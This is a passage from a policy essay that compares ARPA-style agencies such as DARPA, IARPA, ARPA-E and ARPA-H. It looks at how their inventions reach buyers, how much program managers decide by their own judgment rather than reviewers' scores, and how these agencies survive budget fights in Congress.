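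Other Pentagon programs have also had trouble. GAO assessed 44 completed projects in the Rapid Innovation Program and found that half had reached acquisition programs or other users. The other half had not, even though the military was the intended buyer. These projects were not a random test of the military as a customer, and GAO thought it too early to judge the program as a whole. Even technologies that reach a user may not achieve much. In another study, GAO found that most of the transition programs it reviewed stopped tracking technologies after the handover, so they had limited knowledge of what the technologies achieved.

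### IARPA and the intelligence agencies

Of these agencies, IARPA most resembles DARPA in having a government customer, and it works harder than DARPA to keep that customer involved. Representatives of the intelligence agencies take part in program pitches and proposal reviews. They also join a review every six months to decide whether each team, and the program as a whole, should continue. During the second or third year, IARPA and the interested agency usually draw up a transition plan, with help from a full-time chief of technology transition.

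IARPA spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing and evaluation. It runs many programs as tournaments, in which several teams pursue the same goal and IARPA scores them on the same measures. It typically cuts at least one team in each phase. The tests help managers choose between approaches. They also help get new tools into use, because an agency considering a tool has evidence of its performance that did not come from the inventor.

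In July 2017 IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, told Bonvillian that 70% of the programs past their midpoint had achieved at least one transition to an intelligence agency. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from the head of the agency. A program would count if one agency had taken up one of its tools, even if nobody used the rest of its work. The figure also doesn't show how widely the agency used the tool or whether it improved intelligence, and much of that information is probably secret. The 70% is not comparable with the half of projects that found users in the Rapid Innovation Program, because it counts whole programs, some of them unfinished, rather than individual projects that had ended.

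Relying on a single customer can also leave a technology without another buyer. IARPA, for example, has worked on processing languages of little commercial interest and on kinds of computing with few near-term commercial uses. If the intelligence agencies don't want the results, companies are unlikely to take them. The agencies can describe their needs and make the first purchase, but they lack the Pentagon's large industrial base and network of laboratories, so they are less able than the military to turn a prototype into a finished product. Bonvillian still counts IARPA as an example of the extended pipeline because it can draw on the budgets of the agencies it serves.

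### Energy and health

ARPA-E has tried to use staff to provide some of what a customer would. Its technology-to-market advisers work alongside program directors and help teams plan how to get their inventions into use. An adviser can find out what a utility would want from a battery and introduce the inventors to investors, but can't place an order. The National Academies committee wanted ARPA-E to rethink this effort. Azoulay and colleagues regard transition as a major challenge for all ARPAs, especially those without a public customer.

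In 2006 Chu told the House Committee on Science that raising capital for proven clean energy technologies should not be a problem, because the world market was potentially vast. *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, a 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by former DARPA program managers John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, describes what happened next. Venture capitalists, who usually want very high returns within five to ten years, invested in clean energy during the late 2000s. Many of the technologies took too long, needed too much capital or had no obvious market. Returns were poor, and by 2016 venture investment had collapsed.

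Chu was talking about proven technologies, so this doesn't quite refute him. But an ARPA-E project usually ends with a prototype, and somebody has to pay to prove that it works at full size before ordinary lenders will finance it. In defense, the Pentagon can pay for that. In energy, a few wealthy backers have set up funds that wait longer for returns, such as Breakthrough Energy Ventures, but Paschkewitz and Patt doubt there are enough billionaires to do this on a large scale.

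ARPA-H is in a different position from ARPA-E, though the former Pentagon research director argues that both agencies stand outside the organizations that will use their work. The Department of Health and Human Services doesn't treat most patients, and the Department of Energy doesn't supply electricity to homes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration usually has to approve a new treatment, then insurers have to agree to pay for it, and then hospitals and doctors have to decide to use it. The ARPA-H version of the Heilmeier questions, which asks about cost, access and user experience, makes managers think about some of these decisions early, but it doesn't give them a buyer.

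On the other hand, health has customers who will pay a great deal for something new if it works, including the federal government, through Medicare, its insurance program for older people. The regulator can help too. According to Paschkewitz and Patt, venture capital has done well in biotechnology because the market is well defined and government approval helps investors assess the technical risk. Approval resembles IARPA's independent testing in this respect. They report that the share of top-selling drugs originating outside the large pharmaceutical companies rose from 15% to 80% over about 20 years.

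ARPA-H can make more difference in neglected parts of medicine than it could with conventional drugs, but it may have more trouble finding anyone to take over that work.

### Does the country need more ARPAs or more buyers?

Paschkewitz and Patt take the argument about customers further than Mowery did. They think the United States already has plenty of organizations doing goal-oriented research, and that its real weakness is diffusion, the spread of new technology from its inventors to the many companies and consumers who could use it. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that the United States grew rapidly in the late nineteenth century because it was good at adopting inventions, even though European powers were creating more of them. Another ARPA would produce more inventions without removing the obstacles to their adoption.

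They blame several gaps in the system. Academic research mostly reaches other academics, and universities reward publishing research more than putting it to use. The big corporate laboratories that used to connect scientists with business needs have mostly disappeared. Companies that want to build physical products are often too expensive for venture capitalists and too risky for banks.

*Issues in Science and Technology* published three responses to the essay the following winter, in *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*. The chief technology officer of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, replied that ARPAs are good at some of what the essay recommends, such as bringing disciplines together and finding new routes out of the laboratory, and proposed another ARPA for technologies such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology. It would serve the economy instead of one department's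 mission. Such an agency would lack even the clear mission that Azoulay and colleagues consider more important than a customer, unless somebody turned "competitiveness" into measurable goals.

In a response to Paschkewitz and Patt, the head of Speculative Technologies, a private organization based on the ARPA model, argued that program managers can work on diffusion if they choose to. The response credited DARPA with SEMATECH, a consortium of American semiconductor companies that Paschkewitz and Patt had praised for spreading innovations. This gives DARPA rather too much credit. According to Azoulay and colleagues, 14 companies created the consortium in 1987, and DARPA channeled $100 million a year in federal money to it, matching the companies' own contributions. SEMATECH does show that DARPA can support diffusion, but it had an industry ready to pay half the cost and use the results.

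In the third response, a senior vice president at Columbia University argued that American inventions in software, biotechnology and medical devices reach the market fairly well, and narrowed the complaint to materials, climate technology and computer hardware. In those fields, factories are expensive, profits are often thin, and many inventions are components that are no use on their own. This is persuasive, and it fits the difference between ARPA-E's position and ARPA-H's. It also means the case against another ARPA depends on the field. An agency for software could rely on existing investors and buyers much more than an agency for new building materials.

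The diffusion critique is strongest as advice about where to spend additional money. Paying for more prototypes achieves little if good ones are already going unused, and helping people buy existing products achieves little if those products are too poor or too expensive for anyone to want. Paschkewitz and Patt give examples of unused prototypes, but they don't estimate how many useful inventions lack buyers, or compare the return on a new ARPA with the return on the measures they prefer.

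### Substitutes for a military customer

The simplest substitute is for another part of government to buy the product. Fuchs suggested that the military and civilian agencies could provide an early market for some energy technologies when they buy vehicles, lighting, and heating and cooling equipment. The government accounts for a small part of energy demand, but it can still be a useful first customer. In the battery example above, a buyer had to take 80,000 kilowatt-hours of storage to bring the price down to a level utilities could afford, which is a small amount of storage for a national grid. The government must be willing to pay extra for a product that may never become cheap, and purchasing officials have little to gain from taking that risk.

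An advance purchase commitment, or advance market commitment, is a promise to buy a certain amount of a product before it exists. The United States made such promises for COVID-19 vaccines. The government doesn't pay if the product never arrives, and the promise gives investors a reason to finance development, so it can help with two of the three things a military customer provides. But the government has to describe what it wants in advance, which is easier for a vaccine against a known virus than for a technology whose best use is still unclear. The vaccines are also a favorable case because the need was urgent and enormous, while a new battery has to compete with power plants that already work.

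Regulation and taxes change what everyone else wants to buy. Mowery's examples were mileage standards for cars, efficiency requirements and carbon taxes. These measures can create a much larger market than government purchases could, but they tend to help existing technologies first. Suppose a carbon tax raised the price that utilities would pay for storage from $100 to $130 per kilowatt-hour. The company in the example could then sell its third batch of batteries, at $128, but somebody would still have to buy the first two at $200 and $160. Mowery saw the early benefit to existing technologies as an advantage, because many good ones were going unused, but it is less helpful to an ARPA, whose inventions start out expensive.

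Tax credits and subsidies can lower the price directly. In 2023, Paschkewitz and Patt wrote that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was already turning carbon capture and American battery manufacturing from certain losses into potential sources of profit. They also recommended blended finance, in which the government invests alongside private companies or guarantees their loans. This could pay for the large demonstration projects that investors avoid.

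Companies will build factories in response to such policies only if they expect the policies to last. Mowery had warned that energy policy changed too often for this, and later events have supported him. A budget law passed in July 2025 ended the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for electric car buyers that September and cut short the credits for new wind and solar power. A company that had designed a product around the electric car credits lost part of its market little more than three years after the act passed. A purchase contract with a fixed quantity and price would have protected it better, because the government generally has to compensate a supplier when it cancels a contract.

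None of these measures does much to help an ARPA's managers learn what users need. Kenderdine proposed learning this from advisory groups of people who invest in, develop and deploy energy technology. Fuchs wanted two separate councils, one of people who understood the energy problem and one of scientists who would look for solutions. Either proposal might help, but utilities, oil companies and environmental groups would still want different things.

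A research agency could do more if another organization agreed to buy products that met its technical targets. ARPA-E's storage program specified how much a system should cost, how quickly it should reach full power and how long it should run. Those requirements are most of what a government would need to write into an advance purchase commitment. If another agency had promised to buy the first systems that met them, the teams would have had a customer before they had a product. That agency would have needed a purchasing budget, and it would have had to trust the ARPA-E program director's choice of targets.

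## Can program managers outside defense be trusted to choose projects?

Applicants and taxpayers already trust a temporary official, the program manager, to choose ARPA-E's projects. If a government promised to buy whatever met the agency's targets, it would also be trusting that official to have set them well. Staff at a conventional funder can justify a rejection by pointing to the panel's scores, but a program manager who departs from the scores has to defend a personal judgment.

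### Who can overrule a manager?

Managers have the most freedom once the agency has approved their program. Joshua Elliott, who worked at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that after approval he called for proposals, picked the ones he wanted and took his list to his office's leaders, who signed off on it. After that, managers generally brief their office or the agency's leaders once a year.

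Windham writes in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that DARPA has no separate office to audit or evaluate its programs. Managers and office directors judge the work as it proceeds, and the agency formally reviews every program each year. Some heads of DARPA have made managers get formal approval before changing a milestone, while others have cared less about the original milestones. The Pentagon's inspector general, the White House budget office and Congress oversee the agency but don't try to manage the details. Windham thinks DARPA has earned this restraint by avoiding scandals and producing successes, which a new agency would not yet have.

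The law gives ARPA-E program directors significant discretion in recommending projects, "as opposed to strict reviewer scoring," in the words of the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). It also requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The clause on selection once referred to taking advice, but Congress later deleted that reference, as the notes to Counsel Stack's copy of the law show.

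At ARPA-E, outside experts review the short concept papers, and another set of experts scores the full proposals. Applicants can then reply to the criticisms. The program director reads all of this and recommends a list of projects to the head of the agency, who makes the formal decision. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that, according to staff, the head follows the recommendation in the vast majority of cases.

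ARPA-E's program directors, then, choose projects by their own judgment rather than a panel's ranking, and must justify their choices to the agency's leaders. Several said they ignored the scores and read the reviewers' comments. They could discount a reviewer who was working outside their field or who marked everyone low. They could also pick projects that complemented one another. BEEST, a 2010 program on batteries for electric cars, backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium, so that one approach might work if another failed. Outside reviewers would have trouble choosing such a mix, because each typically sees only a few of the proposals.

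The reviews also give ARPA-E some political protection, which DARPA needs less. Windham points out that rejected applicants can complain to Congress, and he credits ARPA-E with building support by using transparent procedures and giving useful advice even to applicants it turns down. Researchers can also use the review scores to compare the program directors' choices with those a panel would probably have made, which is impossible where an agency collects no scores.

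### What the directors did with the scores

Goldstein and Kearney made this comparison using ARPA-E's internal records. They studied 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, which reviewers had scored from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management. Each proposal had an average of three reviews, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. They left out the agency's open calls, which accept ideas on any energy technology, because several program directors take part in those decisions.

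For each program, Goldstein and Kearney counted the projects ARPA-E had selected and set a cutoff that the same number of top-scoring proposals would pass. BEEST funded nine of the 74 proposals it received, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. A funder that chose by score alone would have rejected every proposal below the cutoff. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had scored below their program's cutoff. When they ranked proposals by lowest score instead of average, the share was 52%, and by highest score it was 47%.

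The directors gave the reviewers' scores some weight, but much less than a strict ranking would have. Of the projects they chose, 55% came from below the line, compared with none under a strict ranking and about 69% under a lottery, because ARPA-E turned down 69% of proposals. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if ARPA-E had followed the ranking.

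These figures may exaggerate the difference between ARPA-E and a conventional funder. Members of a real panel often discuss the proposals and can change one another's minds. ARPA-E's reviewers also gave their scores before the applicants replied to them, so a director may sometimes have chosen a low-scoring proposal because the applicant had a good reply.

ARPA-E's directors seemed to like proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as scores of 5, 5 and 2, but the directors tended to favor proposals with the second set of scores. Once Goldstein and Kearney allowed for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score made no measurable difference. They also found that, among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed more. That result is less secure, because it lost statistical significance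 when they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, whereas the preference for a high top score became stronger.

Directors were also more likely to select proposals that reviewers called "creative," even when the average score was the same. But only 2% of reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 words the study tested, so this may be a coincidence.

### Did the low-scoring projects do worse?

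On average, the low-scoring projects did about as well as the others in their first few years. The table shows how often projects produced various early results, and how much more or less often the low-scoring ones did. The comparison accounts for differences in the program, the size of the initial award and the type of organization leading the project.

| Early result | All projects | Difference for projects with low average scores |
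|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points |
| A step toward the market, such as private funding or a new company | 32% | +3.1 points |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 points |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 points |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but 165 projects are too few to rule out sizable ones. The margin of error on the patent figure is about 23 points in either direction. Projects with a low score from their harshest reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results, though the second gap was only marginally significant. Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. But the harshest reviewers may also have identified real weaknesses in those projects.

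The study couldn't follow the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected, because nobody knows what they would have achieved with the money. Its results therefore don't show whether the directors chose better than a panel would have.

The results may be similar because the directors were good at finding proposals that reviewers had undervalued, or because the reviewers' scores were poor predictors from the start, in which case drawing lots might have worked just as well. Goldstein and Kearney cite conflicting evidence from the National Institutes of Health. Li and Agha found in 2015 that better-scoring grants led to more publications and citations. A year later, Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that scores predicted results only for the very best-rated grants. Lauer and colleagues found no link between scores and results at one of the institutes after allowing for the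 size of the grant.

ARPA-E's records show that directors used their freedom without obvious harm to early results, but not that they had better judgment than the reviewers. The case for backing disputed proposals depends on a few very large successes, which can't be identified from publications and patents in the first six years.

Goldstein and Kearney began the study as consultants to the National Academies and circulated a first version in May 2017. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the 2024 version as a working paper, without peer review. The paper discloses that Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded.

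### Changing projects after choosing them

In *Know when to fold 'em* (*Research Policy*, 2020), Goldstein and Kearney studied how ARPA-E used its power to change or end projects. Program staff often changed projects, especially their length, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. This is consistent with ARPA-E ending projects early when they missed major milestones.

Even so, the 165 projects in the selection study were planned to last 2.2 years on average and lasted 2.7, while the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. An extension isn't always a reward, since a team that has fallen behind may also need more time.

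ARPA-E projects that had their time or money cut produced fewer early results than other projects of about the same final size. This would happen if staff were good at identifying weak projects. But the cuts themselves may explain some of the difference, for instance if a team ran out of money before it could write up its findings. To separate the two explanations, ARPA-E would have to let some failing projects continue and track their results.

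Managers may also have to abandon their own ideas. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causal relationships from text using older methods. When large language models arrived, he replaced it with a fine-tuned model that worked at least as well on the first attempt. His freedom as a manager made the switch easier, but it could also have let someone less willing to scrap four years of work continue with the old software.

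### The dangers of discretion

The more freedom an agency gives its staff, the more its results depend on their ability. Azoulay and colleagues call this "the dark side of discretion." A poor program director can waste an entire program, while a poor reviewer has limited influence on a panel. ARPA-E has only about 15 directors at a time. Directors also need more than scientific judgment. Elliott says he took on too many programs and was slow to learn how much of the job was managing people.

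Bad managers can also be hard to hold to account. Someone who leaves after three years has no career at the agency to protect, which makes it easier both to take risks and to escape the consequences. Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's failure doesn't necessarily affect the manager's next job. Reputation helps somewhat, because other researchers see how managers perform and good managers can go on to senior posts. But a manager thinking about the next job also has a reason to please possible employers, some of whom may be applying for funding.

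Conflicts of interest are common because ARPA-E hires its program directors from the same research communities it funds. If a director has a conflict over a proposal, another director oversees the review and manages any resulting project. This rule can deal with an application from a former colleague, but it does less about directors who design a whole program around the approach they have spent their careers on, because the bias is then in the call for proposals.

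Replacing the director with a panel wouldn't eliminate conflicts of interest, since the people who know a field best tend to have ties to it. National Academies (2026) disclosed conflicts for two members of its own committee evaluating ARPA-E. One advised an investment firm that backed clean energy technologies, some of which had ARPA-E funding. The other oversaw national laboratory employees who had ARPA-E funding. The National Academies judged that it needed their expertise and couldn't avoid the conflicts. Still, a panel makes it harder for one person's interests to decide the outcome.

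Researchers also take a risk when they talk to a manager. Managers need to hear about unpublished work to design a program, and they often talk to several competing teams. The DARPA manager's call to IBM about silicon-germanium helped the field, but the researchers who had told him about their work had to trust him not to give their results away. Azoulay and colleagues warn that an agency that is careless with such ideas can lose its reputation as a partner and stop hearing the ideas its programs depend on.

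### Should researchers choose for themselves?

Some funders avoid many of these problems by choosing good scientists and letting them decide what to work on. Azoulay and colleagues sort funders by where ideas come from and who controls the work afterward.

| | Researcher controls the work | Funder controls the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher proposes the direction** | Howard Hughes Medical Institute; some programs of the National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation | Venture capital |
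| **Funder sets a mission** | Gates Foundation; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | ARPA agencies |

The argument for giving researchers freedom is that they usually know their work better than anyone at the funder. They are the first to notice that an experiment is failing or has produced something unexpected, while an ARPA manager may not hear about it until the next quarterly report. Many academics also value control over their research, so an agency that takes it away may put off some of the people it wants.

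The best-known evidence is a 2011 study in which Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators outperformed scientists with National Institutes of Health grants. But Hughes may be good at spotting promise that doesn't yet appear in a scientist's record, in which case its investigators would have done better anyway. Its funding also tends to last longer and involve less oversight, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the freedom to change direction.

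The study is also weak evidence about program managers. The scientists with conventional grants had aims fixed in advance and no ARPA manager to spot problems and help them change those aims. The results therefore count against holding researchers to an old plan more than against active management. The study also measured success by papers in the life sciences, whereas ARPA-E aims for technologies that people will use.

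An agency with a specific target has more reason to keep control. If ARPA-E had given 12 battery researchers money to follow their curiosity, some might have made important discoveries, but nothing would have directed them toward storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour. A manager can also compare rival approaches and move money between them, which the competing teams can't do. This advantage is much smaller when nobody yet knows what the target should be. DARPA's early computing office gave universities a good deal of freedom. Azoulay and colleagues recommend that countries have several kinds of funders.

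### How much autonomy have civilian agencies kept?

ARPA-E's program directors have kept most of their authority over projects. The National Academies' second evaluation of the agency found that directors still use their own expertise and discretion to choose what to fund (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). The evaluation committee recommended performance measures that reward risk taking, presumably because people with the authority to make bold choices don't always use it. The committee also wanted ARPA-E to say more about what it learns from projects that miss their milestones. This would make directors more accountable without giving their decisions to a panel.

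The directors have less protection from officials above the agency. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018) describes a review of research awards that the Department of Energy began in May 2017. The review included ARPA-E's funds and lasted until September. According to SEJ's *Energy Department Review Led To Delays At Green Projects*, it caused staffing and investment problems for energy projects. ARPA-E's directors could still pick the best proposals, but they couldn't make the department release the money.

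IARPA's managers share more of their authority from the start, because the intelligence agencies take part in their reviews. This probably makes the results more useful to those agencies, but it gives managers less room to pursue something the agencies don't yet want.

In July 2026, the White House science office recommended creating new agencies in the style of ARPA and making wider use of alternatives to peer review (Edwards, 2026, *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*). ARPA-E is also trying to make decisions faster. As of December, it was testing a new approach to exploratory research outside its established programs (Patel, 2026, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*). If ARPA-E gains speed by asking for fewer outside reviews, it will also lose some of the evidence people can use to check its directors'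 choices.

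## Did national security make DARPA's failures politically acceptable?

An agency that backs doubtful projects will have many failures to explain to the legislators who fund it. Benjamin Reinhardt, who founded Speculative Technologies and wrote a long guide to how DARPA works, told Science|Business that DARPA has had at least several dozen complete flops for every successful project. Congress has nevertheless funded the agency since 1958.

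A common explanation for why DARPA's failures are politically acceptable is that it works on defense. Nearly everyone in Congress wants a strong military, much military research is secret, and even an expensive failure costs little compared with the rest of the defense budget. An energy or health agency that failed as often would soon be in political trouble, so a civilian agency with DARPA's managers and rules might still be unable to take the same risks.

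The national security explanation combines three kinds of protection, and an agency can have one without the others. If consensus about its goal protects DARPA, a civilian agency with a popular goal could also survive frequent failures. If a small share of a large budget is enough, so could any agency inside a big department. But if DARPA depends on secrecy, hardly any civilian agency could copy it.

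### Consensus

Congress agrees more about defense than about energy. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill for military construction and veterans by 400 votes to 15 in May 2026, while the energy and water bill, which funds ARPA-E, passed committee on a party-line vote. The comparison is crude, because veterans are popular and members vote against spending bills for many reasons.

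The energy bill allows a closer comparison because it funds both ARPA-E and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee proposed 7% more for the nuclear agency in fiscal year 2027 and 14% less for ARPA-E. The department's budget outside the nuclear agency would fall by about 2%, so the cut to ARPA-E was large even compared with other civilian programs. This is good evidence that legislators prefer defense, but weaker evidence that they forgive failure there, since maintaining warheads is different from funding projects that are unlikely to succeed.

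Health research also has a popular goal. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called proposed cuts to biomedical research funded by the National Institutes of Health "inexplicable", and the committee's top Democrat, Patty Murray, challenged them as well. But members of Congress disagreed about what ARPA-H was for when Adam Russell was setting it up. People who all want to cure diseases can still disagree about whether ARPA-H should work on rare cancers or cheaper hospital care.

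### Secrecy

DARPA is less secret than its reputation suggests. Azoulay and colleagues note that the people it funds typically have no military clearances, although its managers may need sensitive information to connect their programs to military needs. Some of its failures have also been very public, such as the two short flights of its hypersonic glider.

DARPA's internal records are much harder to see than ARPA-E's. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever gained access to DARPA's archives, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. ARPA-E opened its records to Goldstein and Kearney, so its critics can find out how often its directors ignored their reviewers, while DARPA's critics have to rely on interviews and anecdotes.

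DARPA has some protection from criticism, which comes from closed files as much as from classified research. Russell, in his Issues in Science and Technology essay, observes that critics can't attack an agency for what it isn't set up to know. He thinks this protection does more harm than good, because an agency that doesn't study its failures can't explain how they help its mission.

Secrecy can also cause political trouble. Under Tony Tether, DARPA classified more of its research and limited foreign citizens' participation. Fuchs lists these restrictions among the changes that angered academic computer scientists, who complained publicly in 2005.

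### A small share of a large budget

DARPA's share of the defense budget is small, and ARPA-E's share of its own department's budget is not much larger. The table compares the president's request for DARPA with the size of the Senate's 2027 defense bill, as reported in Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*.

| Agency | Its budget | Compared with | Share |
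|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $5.039 billion requested for 2027 | Senate defense bill, $1.07 trillion | 0.5% |
| ARPA-E | $350 million for 2026 | Whole Department of Energy, $49.1 billion | 0.7% |
| ARPA-E | $350 million for 2026 | Department of Energy without the nuclear agency, $23.7 billion | 1.5% |

Leaving out nuclear weapons doubles ARPA-E's share, but only to 1.5%, and DARPA's share would also rise if it were compared with military research alone. The $945 million requested for ARPA-H is small for a department that runs Medicare. All three agencies have small shares, but that has not stopped President Trump from repeatedly trying to close or shrink ARPA-E. Its size may even have made this easier, since few voters would notice if it disappeared.

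Project size may matter more. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that ARPA-E had provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects by 2026, an average of about $2.5 million each. A typical failure is therefore too small to make the news. A civilian agency can protect itself this way by funding many small projects, but it will then struggle to pay for anything that needs a large demonstration.

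### When national security didn't protect DARPA

In the early 1960s, DARPA's director Jack Ruina put scientific merit ahead of immediate usefulness to the military, and the agency supported basic research with no foreseeable military application. The Vietnam War made this harder to sustain because it pushed research toward military purposes and made people worry about the influence of defense money on universities.

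Congress responded with the Mansfield Amendment, part of the defense authorization act for 1970. It barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Fuchs reports that the amendment was short-lived, but that its effect on government research, especially defense research, lasted much longer by shortening time horizons. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, and three years later George Heilmeier arrived and demanded deliverables. The amendment was only one cause of this shift, because the war was already pushing the agency in the same direction.

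Reinhardt suggests that the closer oversight may have made DARPA less ambitious. He sees a stark difference between what it seeded before 1972, including weather satellites, personal computing and the internet, and later work such as the BigDog walking robot and the contest that got self-driving cars started. The comparison leaves out stealth aircraft, which came after 1972. Reinhardt also blames changes unrelated to Congress, such as the disappearance of many independent research organizations. The timing is consistent with his suggestion about oversight, but also with other explanations.

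DARPA got into trouble again when it moved closer to industry. During the 1980s the agency helped American companies compete with Japan, and in 1990 its director, Craig Fields, had to leave. Fuchs attributes his departure to too much focus on industry.

Neither complaint was that too many projects had failed. The Mansfield Amendment limited research to projects with a military use, regardless of how promising or hopeless they were. National security may have made it politically safe for DARPA to fail at military research, but it didn't protect other kinds of research, even when they succeeded. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the DARPA of the 1960s, because some of its most admired results came from its broad view of what counted as defense.

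### The attempts to close ARPA-E

ARPA-E has faced a more direct threat. The first Trump administration proposed closing it in four annual budgets in a row. The second has instead asked Congress to cut its budget by more than half.

| Fiscal year | What the administration wanted | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Close the agency | Raised its budget by 5.2%, to $306 million |
| 2018 | Close the agency | Kept it |
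| 2019 | Close the agency | Provided $366 million |
| 2020 | Close the agency | Kept it |
| 2021 | Close the agency and take back $332 million in uncommitted funds | Kept it |
| 2026 | Cut its budget from $460 million to $200 million | Provided $350 million |
| 2027 | Cut its budget from $350 million to $200 million | Undecided; the House committee proposed $300 million |

ARPA-E came closest to losing its funding in 2017. Under the administration's plan for fiscal year 2018, its staff would stay only to administer the remaining money (Congressional Research Service, *The President's FY2018 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*). House appropriators agreed and released a draft bill that would have defunded the agency. AIP reported at the time that key senators were resisting. Congress eventually increased funding for almost all of the Department of Energy's applied energy research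 (Thomas 2018, *Final FY18 Appropriations*).

The administration proposed closing ARPA-E again the next year, but Congress gave it $366 million, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOE Program Cuts Proposed for FY19*. By the 2021 budget request, AIP wrote that Congress had generally ignored the administration's plans for applied energy research. ARPA-E's budget reached $460 million in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2025).

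The president has had more success asking Congress to cut ARPA-E's budget than asking it to close the agency. In January 2026 Congress gave ARPA-E 24% less than the year before, and less than in 2019 even before adjusting for inflation. Party control doesn't explain the change, because Republicans held both chambers in 2017 and 2018 as well as in 2025 and 2026. Legislators may find it easier to compromise over a budget than over an agency's existence. In 2026 they settled slightly above the midpoint between the old budget and the president's request, and the House committee has done the same in its figure for 2027. If this continues, a president could shrink ARPA-E year after year without persuading Congress to close it.

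The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy bill on November 12. Congress has until December 11 to pass the spending bills or agree on another temporary measure.

None of these proposals followed a finding that ARPA-E had failed. In 2017 a National Academies committee found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing, or on a path to failing", as MIT Technology Review reported. The political dispute has been about what the agency is for. By law, ARPA-E is supposed to reduce energy imports and greenhouse gas emissions and make the economy more energy-efficient, and politicians can support some of these goals without the others. The administration's 2027 request would have the agency concentrate on artificial intelligence, fusion fuels and critical minerals, and no longer prioritizes emissions, according to ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department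 of Energy*.

Some redirection makes sense. According to Grist, the National Academies' 2026 report also recommended moving away from renewables and electric vehicles, toward harder problems. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have become far cheaper since ARPA-E began, and an agency for young technologies should leave mature ones to others. But while managers can plan for a technology maturing, an election can change their goal halfway through a program. An ARPA-E program can take 18 months to design and another three years to carry out, which is longer than a presidential term. DARPA's managers have much less reason to worry that the next president will stop treating defense as a priority.

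### The price of having defenders

ARPA-E needed allies to survive these fights, and Russell thinks every ARPA does. Most of its managers leave after a few years, so it lacks the career officials who defend other agencies. It relies on legislators, senior executives, customers and the researchers it funds to protect its budget and prevent interference. DARPA can turn to the military for this help, while ARPA-E depends more on outsiders.

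Universities and scientific groups have done much of the work of arguing for ARPA-E. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025) asked Congress for $500 million for fiscal year 2026, when the president wanted $200 million, and argued that the money was crucial to winning "the global technology race" and ensuring American "energy dominance". The Association of American Universities, in *ARPA-E* (2026), credits DARPA with helping to create the internet, GPS and stealth, and compares American spending on energy research with China's. Both groups' case for clean energy research sounds a lot like the case for defense research. This may win votes from legislators who don't care about emissions, but it also encourages them to judge ARPA-E by whether it helps the United States compete with China.

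Russell worries that powerful supporters will want something in return. They often have firm opinions about what an ARPA should fund and whom it should hire, and many want impressive technology within months. An agency that needs their help next year has a reason to choose problems with fairly obvious solutions. This would give it successes to show them, but other funders could have paid for the same work. Russell would like supporters to protect an agency without interfering in it.

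Relying on researchers for political support creates another difficulty. ARPA-E's managers are supposed to end projects that miss their milestones, and some of those projects belong to the universities that lobby for its budget. The agency probably won't lose a university's support by ending one project, but it might if its director moved most of its money from universities to companies.

In 2017, the National Academies committee recognized the danger of short-term pressure and advised against reforms that would push ARPA-E toward easier, quicker results. But the agency still needed allies, and that need soon grew.

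### Does survival show tolerance of failure?

Congress has continued to fund ARPA-E, but this mostly shows support for its budget. A legislator can vote for the agency because a local university receives its grants, or because energy research seems worthwhile in general, without knowing that most high-risk projects fail.

Russell suggests looking at what an agency's supporters praise. Supporters who value what it learns from failed projects probably understand the risks it takes, while those who advertise only its successes may be encouraging it to avoid risk. ARPA-E's supporters mostly advertise its successes. The Energy Sciences Coalition points to a "15-year track record of success", and Hiar quotes the National Academies' count of at least 173 companies formed as a result of the agency's funding. But this is weak evidence that supporters are pressing ARPA-E to choose safer projects, because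 people asking for money nearly always talk about success, and DARPA's admirers do the same.

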